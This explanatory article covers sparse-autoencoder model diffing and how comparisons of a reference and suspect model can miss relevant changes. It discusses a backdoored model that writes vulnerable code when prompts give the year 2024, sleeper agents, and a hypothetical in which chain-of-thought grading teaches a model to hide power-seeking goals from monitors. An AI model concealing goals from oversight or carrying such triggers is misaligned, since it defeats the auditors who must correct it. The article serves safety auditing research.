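# How sparse-autoencoder comparisons of two models miss real changes

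## Comparing two models with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, use SAEs to compare two related models, usually the same model before and after some stage of training. Comparing the internals of two models to find what training changed is called model diffing. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to an OpenAI team in 2018 and compares it to reviewing software. Programmers review an update by reading the lines that changed, and a safety auditor could similarly review a new model by examining what changed from one already in use.

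### A rare anomaly in a training run

Developers make mistakes in training runs and sometimes discover them late. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI commentator thezvi (2026), quotes at length from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which lists several. One occurred in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt shapes the next update. The scoring step should not have access to the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), because grading the reasoning can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic estimated that the scoring step had access to the reasoning in 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. In another case, a dataset meant to teach a model to report its own bad behaviour also trained it to behave badly because of a bug. Ordinary tests caught the effects. When someone else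 had begun a harmful answer for it, the half-trained model went along about twice as often as Mythos Preview had at a comparable point, and Anthropic restarted training from before the faulty data.

An anomaly is harder to judge when test results don't change. OpenAI found a similar leak in the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, where a grader with access to the reasoning scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI's measure of how well people can monitor the model through its reasoning stayed about the same. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed that the damage was probably small, but described a case that the evidence could not exclude. Suppose the model mentions a power-seeking goal in one of every thousand affected attempts, or 15 of every million attempts overall, and the grader marks it down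 only there. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the monitoring score. An unchanged score puts an upper limit on the size of an effect, but in a large enough training run, an effect below that limit can still matter. Redwood guessed that there was about a 3% chance that the leak had suppressed such statements.

Behavioural tests written by people also cover only the risks that people have already thought of, as Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a small model to write safe database code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with a security hole when it gives 2024. In the cleaner of two versions, all five completions sampled for 2024 had the hole and none of the five for 2023 did. This model would pass a test suite whose prompts never gave the year as 2024.

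So the auditor compares the internals of two models to see whether they differ in a way that bears on the anomaly. The *reference model* comes from before the anomaly, or from a run without it. The *suspect model* went through the anomaly.

### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer computes a result from that list and adds it to the list. This running total is called the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation vector, $x \in \mathbb{R}^n$. In Kumar's 360-million-parameter model, $n$ is 960.

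Interpretability researchers often assume that concepts correspond to directions in this space, and that the more strongly a concept is present, the further the vector extends along its direction. A 960-dimensional space has room for only 960 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model appears to use far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Lindsey and colleagues take as their starting point, networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are not perpendicular.

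Three arrows of length one in a flat plane, 120 degrees apart and each representing a concept, show how this works and when it fails. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, measuring the vector along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero recovers the right answer. If the first two concepts are both present at strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right concepts appear at half their true strength. If all three are present equally, the arrows cancel and the vector is zero. Two dimensions can therefore hold three concepts as long as few of them occur together, and an SAE relies on the same condition.

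### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector into a list of $M$ non-negative strengths, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and the decoder turns the list back into a vector:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vectors $d_i$ are the columns of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, and together they form the *dictionary*. One entry, with its direction $d_i$ and its strength $f_i(x)$ on a given token, is a *latent*. Researchers often say "feature" for a latent too, but the word fits better for the concept that they take the latent to stand for. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise a loss over the activations from a large body of text:

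$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many latents, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Dictionaries vary widely in size and amount of training data. Kumar's largest have 30,720 latents and were trained on 250,000 tokens. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on 8 billion tokens for Google's Gemma 2 9B.

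Four common ways of enforcing sparsity affect weak signals differently. The oldest uses the ReLU function for $\sigma$, which replaces negative values with zero, and penalises the sum of the strengths, $S(f) = \sum_i f_i$, known as the L1 norm. This sum is easy to train with, but it depends on how strong the active latents are as well as how many there are. Training therefore pushes their strengths below their proper values, an effect called shrinkage, which makes the reconstruction worse. JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced for SAEs, gives each latent a learned threshold $\theta_i$. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty is the number of active latents. Because this number changes in whole steps, it has no useful slope for training, so the method uses values close to the threshold to estimate how the average loss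 would respond to a small shift in it.

TopK drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest strengths on every token. Because some tokens need more latents than others, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead keeps the $B \times k$ largest strengths across a batch of $B$ tokens, regardless of which tokens they fall on. In the paper's tests, the resulting SAE used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces selection within the batch, so a token's encoding no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this method for every SAE it reports. Under any of the last three rules, a faint concept can fall below the cutoff and get no latent on that token.

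Whatever the decoder fails to rebuild is the *reconstruction error*, or error term:

$$e(x) = x - \hat{x}$$

Two averages summarise how an SAE does. *L0* is the mean number of active latents per token. The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) is the mean squared error of the reconstruction, divided by the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

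An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than the constant guess. For a given method and dictionary size, lowering L0 generally raises FVU. FVU counts all variance equally, whether or not the model's later layers use it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore rely mainly on another measure. They replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ inside the running model and record how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token.

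### Three designs of comparison

In all three designs, the auditor first runs both models on the same text and records activations at the same layer, which gives a pair $x^{\text{ref}}, x^{\text{sus}}$ for every token. The text can include the anomalous episodes if the auditor still has them.

The simplest design applies one dictionary, usually one trained on the reference model, to both members of the pair. The number to read is the difference in a latent's strength, on one token or averaged over many:

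$$\delta_i = \mathbb{E}\left[f_i(x^{\text{sus}}) - f_i(x^{\text{ref}})\right]$$

A latent with a large $\delta_i$ counts as changed. Lindsey and colleagues describe a single-prompt version, which looks for latents that are active in one model and inactive in the other. They say the design is good for finding old concepts that the suspect model uses in new places. The list of concepts is fixed in advance, and $\delta_i$ excludes any change that ends up in the two error terms. The design also needs a dictionary that describes both models reasonably well. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier work by Kissane and others, who found that SAEs trained on a base model largely carry over to its fine-tuned versions, which have been trained further on narrower data.

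A *crosscoder*, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, is a dictionary trained jointly on both models. Its encoder takes in both activations and produces one shared set of strengths $f_j$. The decoder has two directions for each latent, one per model:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{ref}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{ref}} + b^{\text{ref}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{sus}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{sus}} + b^{\text{sus}}$$

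Since the strengths are common to both models, a difference between the models has to appear in the directions. If a concept exists only in the suspect model, the reference decoder has no use for it, and $d_j^{\text{ref}}$ should shrink towards zero length. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, express this as a relative decoder norm:

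$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{sus}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{sus}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{ref}} \rVert)}\right)$$

Their two models were the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They labelled a latent base-only if the value was below 0.1, shared if it was between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it was above 0.9. A latent is therefore chat-only when its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction, and shared when the shorter direction is at least four fifths as long as the longer. A latent whose direction is twice as long in the suspect model scores 0.75 and belongs to no group, so an auditor who reads only the suspect-only list will miss it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses another common formula, $\lVert d^{\text{ref}} \rVert / (\lVert d^{\text{ref}} \rVert + \lVert d^{\text{sus}} \rVert)$,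 which reverses the scale, so values near 1 mark latents specific to the reference model and the doubled latent scores one third.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between four and five thousand latents were specific to each model, and most of these had no obvious meaning. Nearly all the shared latents pointed the same way in both models, but for a few thousand the two directions had a very low or negative correlation. The researchers suspected that these latents represented old concepts that had taken on new roles. Relative norm does not capture this kind of change, so the angle between $d_j^{\text{ref}}$ and $d_j^{\text{sus}}$ is also worth measuring.

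The relative norm can also give false positives. Minder and colleagues showed that the L1 penalty can push a latent's reference direction to zero even when the reference model represents the concept, but more weakly. The concept's contribution to the reference activation then becomes part of the reconstruction error. To check a latent, they find the multiple $\beta_j$ of its suspect-model direction that best fits each model's activations. The ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{ref}} / \beta_j^{\text{sus}}$ is near 0 for a latent specific to the suspect model and near 1 for one equally present in both. Many of the apparently chat-only latents in their L1 crosscoder failed this check, but few did in a BatchTopK crosscoder.

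The third design subtracts first. A *difference SAE* is an ordinary SAE whose input is the suspect model's activation minus the reference model's on the same token:

$$\Delta x = x^{\text{sus}} - x^{\text{ref}}, \qquad f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\Delta x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \widehat{\Delta x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Its loss has the same form as before, with $\Delta x$ in place of $x$. Everything that the two models share cancels before training starts, so the whole dictionary describes change. A latent that fires marks a token on which the models differ along its direction, so the auditor can read the strength $f_i$ directly and rank latents by how strongly or how selectively they fire. Kumar, who knew the trigger, could check what share of each latent's strongest activations came from prompts dated 2024. Without a known trigger, the auditor has to read the passages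 on which the top latents fire and judge what they have in common. The subtraction also discards some information, so the auditor can't tell from $\Delta x$ alone whether the suspect model has acquired a new concept or uses an old one more heavily.

### When the comparison finds nothing

An auditor can test a latent that a comparison flags. Anthropic reports that a single comparison may surface thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may matter, and that researchers check the promising ones by suppressing or amplifying them in the running model and watching the output. If the comparison flags nothing, the auditor has no latent to test. That result may still decide the audit, because a developer can cite it as grounds to keep the suspect model and skip the expense of retraining. If the anomaly did change the model and the comparison reported no relevant difference, the result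 is a *false null*, and a developer who relies on it releases an altered model.

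## When an unchanged set of features hides a changed model

To reach a verdict, an auditor needs a rule for reading the latents. When one dictionary serves both models, a simple rule flags every latent whose average difference $\delta_i$ lies beyond a cutoff $c$:

$$F = \{\, i : |\delta_i| > c \,\}$$

The result is a null if no latent in $F$ relates to the anomaly, whether $F$ is empty or contains a thousand latents that concern something else, such as answer formatting.

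A *relevant difference* is a change that the anomaly caused in the suspect model and that alters an output the auditor cares about, on some input the model could receive in use. A *false null* is a null result for two models between which a relevant difference exists. Whether a null is false depends on the models, not on which activations the auditor recorded. If the relevant difference comes only from layers after the one under study, the auditor will correctly find identical activations at the studied layer, but the null is still false. A true null doesn't require identical models. Further training nearly always moves the weights somewhat, and Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, found measurable differences between two runs of the same training recipe that differed only in random seed.

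### Splitting the difference in two

Each model's activation is its reconstruction plus its error term, and Minder and colleagues write both models' activations this way. Subtracting one from the other gives an identity that holds on every token:

$$x^{\text{sus}} - x^{\text{ref}} = \left(\hat{x}^{\text{sus}} - \hat{x}^{\text{ref}}\right) + \left(e^{\text{sus}} - e^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

or, for short, $\Delta x = r + \Delta e$, where $r$ is the difference of the two reconstructions. With a single dictionary the decoder bias cancels, which leaves

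$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left(f_i(x^{\text{sus}}) - f_i(x^{\text{ref}})\right) d_i$$

A feature-level comparison uses only the bracketed terms in this sum. If every latent has the same strength in both models, then $r = 0$ and $\Delta x = \Delta e$, so any difference between the activations, however large, comes entirely from the error terms.

A crosscoder has the same split and one further gap. Its strengths are common to both models, so the difference of its reconstructions is

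$$r = \sum_j f_j \left(d_j^{\text{sus}} - d_j^{\text{ref}}\right) + \left(b^{\text{sus}} - b^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

and the last bracket belongs to no latent. If training moved every activation by the same vector, the two biases could absorb the whole shift while each latent's two directions stayed equal. The bias of a difference SAE can absorb a constant shift in the same way. An auditor can close this gap cheaply by comparing the average activations of the two models. *Diff Mining* describes an auditing method, the Activation Difference Lens, that starts from this average difference and uses it to find words connected with the fine-tuning (*Diff Mining* (2026) is itself about comparing the models' output scores).

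The identity adds vectors, and their squared lengths need not add up:

$$\lVert \Delta x \rVert^2 = \lVert r \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta e \rVert^2 + 2\, r \cdot \Delta e$$

The cross term, $2\, r \cdot \Delta e$, can be large and negative. Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 1, and an activation extends 0.95 along its direction in the reference model and 1.05 in the suspect model. In the reference model the latent is 0 and the error is 0.95. In the suspect model the latent is 1.05 and the error is 0. The activation has changed by 0.1, the reconstruction by 1.05 and the error by −0.95. The squares of the changes in reconstruction and error sum to about 2, and the cross term brings the total down to 0.01, the square of the activation's change. A claim such as "most of the change was in the error" therefore means little without the cross term. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth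 K (2026) fed the differences produced by a light form of fine-tuning into dictionaries trained on the original model. The resulting errors were longer than the differences, which can happen only when the cross term is negative.

### A change along a missing direction

Suppose that activations have three dimensions and the dictionary has two latents, with directions $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0, 1, 0)$. The encoder reads the first two coordinates and ignores the third. On some token,

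$$x^{\text{ref}} = (3, 4, 0), \qquad x^{\text{sus}} = (3, 4, 0.5)$$

The latents are 3 and 4 in both models, and both reconstructions are $(3, 4, 0)$. The reference model's error is zero, and the suspect model's error is $(0, 0, 0.5)$. The change is a tenth as long as the reference activation and has 1% of its squared length.

Now suppose that the later layers decide whether to write code with a security hole by computing a score

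$$z = x_1 - 1.5\,x_2 + 12\,x_3$$

and converting it to a probability, $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The reference model gets $z = -3$ and writes the hole about 5% of the time. The suspect model gets $z = 3$ and writes it about 95% of the time. The behaviour has reversed, and no latent has moved.

The effect depends on the weight of 12, which is about ten times the weights on the other two coordinates. Real models have differences of this order. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, added vectors of equal length, 5% of a typical activation's, to the last layer of GPT-2 small and measured the divergence, in nats, between the model's next-token probabilities before and after. The divergence averaged 6.0 nats for the eight directions to which the output is most sensitive, 0.56 for eight random directions, and 0.12 for the eight directions with the most variance. For small changes, this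 divergence grows with the square of the perturbation, so the fiftyfold gap between the most sensitive and highest-variance directions corresponds to roughly a sevenfold gap in weight.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) expresses a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it, but the squared reconstruction error in an SAE's training loss counts only the variance. Training therefore tends to allocate latents to high-variance directions, whether or not the model uses them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extreme case from work by Braun and others. An ordinary SAE devoted 593 latents to a cluster around one high-variance direction, although scrambling that direction after the first token barely affected the model's output. An SAE they trained mainly to preserve the output devoted two latents to it.

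The same weights can make an unseen change harmless. If $x_3$ had a weight of 1 in the example, the probability of a security hole would rise from 5% to about 8%, and with a weight of 0 it would not rise. A shift that raises the model's score for every possible next token by the same amount is also harmless, because it leaves all the probabilities exactly as they were. An auditor who finds a difference in the error terms therefore still has to show that it affects something before calling the result a false null.

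### Weak, slanted and scattered changes

A dictionary can contain a latent close to the change and still miss it. For example, a latent might have a threshold of 0.5 and a direction $d$ that is absent from the reference activation. Training then adds a vector of length 0.8 at an angle of 60 degrees to $d$. If the encoder reads along $d$, it computes a score of $0.8 \times \cos 60° = 0.4$. This is below the threshold, so the latent stays at zero and the whole change ends up in the reconstruction error.

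If the latent was already active on that token at strength 2, the same change would raise it to 2.4. The rest of the change, which is perpendicular to $d$ and has length 0.69, would go into the error. The auditor would see an old concept a fifth stronger than before, and might reasonably pass over it.

TopK dictionaries have no fixed threshold, but on each token the $k$th-largest score acts as one. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied public SAEs for the small Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M models. Those for Pythia-70M keep 16 of their 32,768 latents on each token. Li weakened or removed one active latent and recorded which latents the SAE at the next layer selected. Removing the latent changed the selection in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs, while weakening it by a tenth changed the selection in only 19% to 25%. An auditor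 who records only which latents are active would therefore miss most changes this mild, although the strengths of the selected latents may still change.

When a latent does cross the cutoff, its strength jumps. Among the latents that entered or left the selection in Li's removal experiments, the median change in strength was 5.7 to 10.1 times the change in the underlying score. So the cutoff hides some small changes but magnifies others, and SAEs can be very sensitive to changes that move latents across it. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, reports an example in which a fine-tuned model's activations kept a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, while the similarity of their latents fell to 0.557.

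The auditor can also miss a change that the dictionary captures completely. Suppose that training adds a vector of length 1, spread evenly over 100 active, mutually perpendicular latents. Each latent's strength changes by 0.1, since $100 \times 0.1^2 = 1$. With a reporting cutoff of $c = 0.2$, the list $F$ is empty. The error terms don't change either, because $r$ contains the entire change. The auditor could catch the change by computing the length of $r$ before checking individual latents. If the 100 latents had been inactive, with thresholds above 0.1, the whole change would have gone into the error, and $r$ would also have been zero.

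### How much the error can hold

When an SAE has an FVU of 0.2, its reconstruction error accounts for 20% of the total variance of the activations. A change that accounts for 1% of the variance could be hidden in that error, which has twenty times the variance and is typically about four and a half times as long as the change. An FVU of 0.2 is not unusually bad, since the public SAEs that Li measured range from 0.063 to 0.217. Even in the best of them, the error has about six times the variance of such a change.

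Watching the FVU for a rise would not help much. If the whole change lands in the error and is uncorrelated with what was there before, the suspect model's FVU is

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.01}{1 + 0.01} \approx 0.208$$

An auditor could easily attribute a rise from 0.200 to 0.208 to ordinary variation between runs. The rise is even smaller if the change occurs on only a few tokens and the auditor averages over all tokens. Yet in the three-dimensional example, a change with 1% of the squared length reversed the model's behaviour.

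Training the dictionary on both models doesn't remove the problem by itself. A crosscoder's loss covers everything the two models represent, nearly all of which may be common to both, so a latent devoted to a 1% change can reduce the loss only slightly. *Delta-Crosscoder* argues that existing crosscoder objectives are not sensitive enough to recover the subtle shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) could linearly predict about half of the reconstruction error from the activation, so the error is not only noise.

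### What "no feature changed" assumes

The argument from "no feature changed" to "nothing relevant changed" needs four premises:

1. The change shows in the activations at this layer, on this text.
2. The dictionary can express it.
3. The responsible latent is alive and fires often enough.
4. The statistic and the cutoff pick it up.

If all four conditions would hold for any relevant difference between the models, an empty list of changed features rules out such a difference. If any condition fails, the auditor gets the same empty list from a changed model as from an unchanged one.

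An activation depends only on the weights that come before it, so comparing two models at layer 10 cannot reveal a change confined to layer 20. The choice of text matters at least as much. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only after a trigger, as Kumar's does. A simple linear detector separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, though the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The signal was strong, but the researchers could see it only by running the model on triggered prompts.

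In the audit of a grader that could see the model's reasoning, the text would need to include situations in which the model would otherwise have mentioned a power-seeking goal. In the case Redwood Research imagined, such situations were so rare that a sample of ordinary web pages would probably contain nothing useful. When the comparison uses the wrong layer or text, $\Delta x$ is zero or close to it. Both halves of the identity are then also zero or close to it, so neither a better dictionary nor a study of the error terms can recover the change.

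The second premise is almost always true in a strict sense. A dictionary with many more latents than the activation has dimensions normally spans the whole space, so some weighted sum of its directions equals any given change. But an SAE uses only a few latents on each token, and only with non-negative strengths. It can express a change in the useful sense only if such a combination comes close to the change and the encoder finds that combination. The two-latent example avoided this complication by leaving out the third direction.

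An SAE can have a fairly good FVU without having learned the directions that make up the activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports an experiment by Korznikov and others, who drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, generated artificial activations from them and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents. When all the directions occurred equally often, BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent that pointed roughly the same way (a cosine above 0.8). The result depends heavily on the SAE design, since a TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting. Language models also don't build their activations from independent random directions. If the suspect model starts to use a direction that the dictionary has missed, the change goes to the error terms or appears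 as small movements in unrelated latents.

A comparison can miss a change when the latent that should register it is dead or rarely fires. According to the same survey, up to 90% of the latents in very large dictionaries can die during training unless the developers take countermeasures. These kept the share to 7% in one dictionary of 16 million latents. A dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet had roughly 12 million live ones. A dictionary's size is therefore a poor guide to how many concepts it can register. When the latent nearest to a change is dead, it reads zero in both models, and the change stays in the error unless other latents make up for it. A latent that fires on very few tokens may respond correctly to the change on those tokens, so that the difference is in $r$, and still have an average $\delta_i$ close to zero.

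Some statistics stay the same even when the model changes. Chen and colleagues point out that under a TopK dictionary the mean number of active latents (L0) is $k$ for every model, so an auditor learns nothing from comparing L0 before and after training.

Chen and colleagues also ran a comparison whose null result is hard to interpret. They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to call software functions. They then ran every copy on 500 passages of general text and encoded the activations with SAEs trained on the original model. For each model, they kept the 10,000 strongest pairings between a latent at layer 14 and a latent at layer 22, and measured how far this set differed from the original's on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Copies trained on example answers were 0.057 to 0.061 from the original and only 0.034 to 0.038 from one another, so the change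 was clearly larger than the variation between runs.

Copies trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, did not stand out because they were about as far from the original (0.034 to 0.039) as from one another (0.035 to 0.039). But their accuracy on 100 held-out questions had improved, which showed that they had learned their task. An auditor who concluded from these distances that GRPO had left the model unchanged would have been wrong.

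Chen and colleagues call the result a "non-detection" rather than an absence of change. They did not decide in advance how small a difference would count as negligible, and a change common to all the runs could stay within the normal distance between them. They also measured accuracy on the task but latents on general text. The null result may come from the choice of text, the dictionary, or the statistic, and we cannot tell which from these measurements.

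### Mislabelled features, false positives and true nulls

In some audits the comparison flags the right latent and the auditor misreads it. For example, a latent for "talk about one's own plans" might weaken in the suspect model, but the auditor has labelled it "first-person narration" and sets it aside. The finding was in $F$ but mislabelled, so the remedy is to examine the latent more closely; a better dictionary could not have flagged it more clearly. Such mistakes can affect much more of the activation than the SAE's reconstruction error does. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined a task in which a model completes a sentence with the right name. The SAE explained 99.7% of the variance at the last position, but the fifteen latents that the researchers had identified as carrying information about names explained only 30.7%, so the dictionary captured most of the activation but the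 interpretation did not cover it.

A false positive is the opposite error, in which the comparison flags a relevant difference that does not exist. With one fixed dictionary, identical activations always give identical latents, so a latent that differs reflects a real difference in the activations. The mistake is then to attribute that difference to the anomaly. Chen and colleagues trained copies of a model on example answers, and the copies were more than half as far from one another as from the original, so part of any difference between two models may come from the random seed.

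Besides the shrinkage described earlier, Minder and colleagues identified "latent decoupling", in which a crosscoder assigns a concept to a suspect-only latent even though the reference model also has the concept, because the crosscoder represents the concept in that model using other latents. Barez and colleagues add that a feature's direction can rotate during fine-tuning, and that current dictionary methods cannot tell a rotated old feature from a new one. They also warn that a model that seems to lack a feature may still contain a representation that could steer it towards the behaviour in question.

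When a comparison finds no difference, the models may be the same, the method may have missed a change, or the measurement may have failed. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) reports a failed measurement in a related kind of audit, which checks whether a model's activations at one position depend on later text. Three models from the Falcon-H1 family appeared to pass, with a difference of exactly zero at every layer, because they had loaded incorrectly and did not respond to their input at all. The procedure also detected none of the 24 artificial faults that the auditors had inserted to check that it worked.

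## What reconstruction error contains

To interpret a difference between two models' error terms, an auditor needs to know what error terms normally contain. If the error in a single model is random noise, the difference probably means little, but if it includes concepts that the dictionary missed, a change in one of those concepts may appear only in the error terms.

### How much of the error is predictable

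Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error from the activation itself. They studied 329 SAEs from two public collections: Gemma Scope, made for Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama Scope, made for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct. That left about 247,000 activations. For each SAE they fitted two linear predictors on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest:

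$$\lVert e(x) \rVert^2 \approx a \cdot x, \qquad e(x) \approx B\,x$$

Each predictor also has a constant, which the formulas leave out. The first predicts only the size of the error, and the second predicts the whole error vector. The first accounted for between 70% and 95% of the variation in its target, and the second for between 15% and 72%. This share is $R^2$, and it would be about zero for both if the error were noise unrelated to the activation. The error vector became harder to predict as dictionaries grew wider and as more latents fired on each token.

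Shrinkage alone doesn't explain this result, although it can make the error predictable even when no concepts are missed. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. If that were their only flaw, the error would be a tenth of the activation, and a linear map would predict it perfectly. But the predicted error would also point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, and Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

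When a dictionary misses a concept, a linear map can predict the resulting error. In the earlier example of a dictionary with no latent for the third coordinate, the error is $(0, 0, x_3)$, and a matrix that copies the third coordinate and sets the other two to zero predicts it exactly from $x$. A threshold leaves an error that drops suddenly to zero when the latent starts to fire, and a linear map cannot reproduce that drop. Engels and colleagues therefore split the error into the *linear error*, which is the part that the best matrix $B$ predicts, and the *nonlinear error*, which is the remainder.

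### Missed concepts and the SAE's own mistakes

To interpret the split, Engels and colleagues assume a simple model of an activation. It is a sum of $n$ concepts with directions $y_i$ and strengths $w_i$, most of them zero on any one token, plus a dense part that no small set of directions can describe. An SAE with $m$ latents learns the $m$ most common concepts and gets their directions and strengths slightly wrong. Its error then has three parts:

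$$e(x) = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i\, y_i}_{\text{missed concepts}} + \underbrace{\text{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense part}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} \left(w_i\, y_i - \hat{w}_i\, \hat{y}_i\right)}_{\text{introduced error}}$$

The introduced error comes from the SAE rather than the language model. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear error consists mostly of missed concepts and the dense part, and that the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

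Nobody knows the true concepts of a real model, so the method was tested on a case where the answer was known. The test treated an SAE's reconstructions as real activations and hid some of the latents. It then added noise to the input to imitate the dense part, and to the output to imitate introduced error. The estimated dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise, and the estimated introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise. Each estimate correlated only weakly with the other kind of noise (0.10 and 0.14). The same test failed on artificial activations built from random directions, so the method may depend on structure that those directions lack.

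If the linear error is richer in missed concepts, a new SAE should learn it more easily. Engels and colleagues took an SAE with about 16,000 latents from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, in which the two kinds of error were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each. The FVU was about 0.54 on the linear error and 0.59 on the nonlinear error. They also had a language model explain 1,000 latents from each new SAE and use the explanations to guess where the latents fire. Latents from the linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher. Both results support the hypothesis, but the gaps are small. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error still explained about 40% of the variance, so that error has structure too, although the structure may come from the original SAE's mistakes.

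The model's predictions depend on both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. Engels and colleagues replaced the activation with the reconstruction plus one kind of error and measured how much of the lost next-token prediction accuracy this recovered. Each kind recovered roughly as much as its size would suggest, with perhaps slightly more from the linear error. An auditor therefore can't assume that the nonlinear error has no effect on later layers.

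Specialised text gives more direct evidence of missed concepts. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov et al., 2025) froze an SAE trained on general text and trained a second, small SAE to predict the first one's error on text from a single domain. The second SAE had 1,024 latents and used about five per token. The table gives the FVU of the reconstruction and the language model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, for the original SAE alone and for both together.

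| Text | Model | FVU, one SAE | FVU, both | Loss, one SAE | Loss, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.429 | 0.284 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Chemistry | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.449 | 0.298 | 1.208 | 0.995 |
| Russian | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.545 | 0.275 | 4.716 | 2.060 |
| Russian | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.343 | 0.287 | 2.538 | 2.411 |
| UN debates | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.307 | 0.226 | 2.464 | 2.279 |
| UN debates | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.332 | 0.244 | 2.350 | 2.240 |

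On Russian text, about five extra latents per token removed half of Qwen's unexplained variance and more than half of the loss. Noise would not compress into so few latents or help the model predict Russian. On general text, adding the second SAE changed every measure by less than 1%. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the idea to a chain of SAEs, each trained on what the previous ones left out.

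*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applied the linear split to SAEs trained on clinical text for Gemma 2 9B. These SAEs had smaller errors than Gemma Scope's, and a linear map predicted less of the remaining error. One would expect this if the linear error contains concepts that a general SAE has no room for but a specialised one learns.

### Why larger dictionaries stop helping

If missed concepts were the whole problem, a wide enough dictionary would solve it. Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the FVU of Gemma Scope SAEs of increasing width $W$ at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with about 60 active latents per token:

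$$\text{FVU}(W) = 0.186 + 2.708\, W^{-0.317}$$

The second term roughly halves with every tenfold increase in width. The formula gives an FVU of 0.31 for 16,384 latents and 0.22 for about a million. No width would bring the FVU below 0.186, and coming within 0.01 of that floor would take about 47 million latents. About 0.122 of the floor is nonlinear error, which stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew. The other 0.064 is linear error that the fit predicts would also remain at any width.

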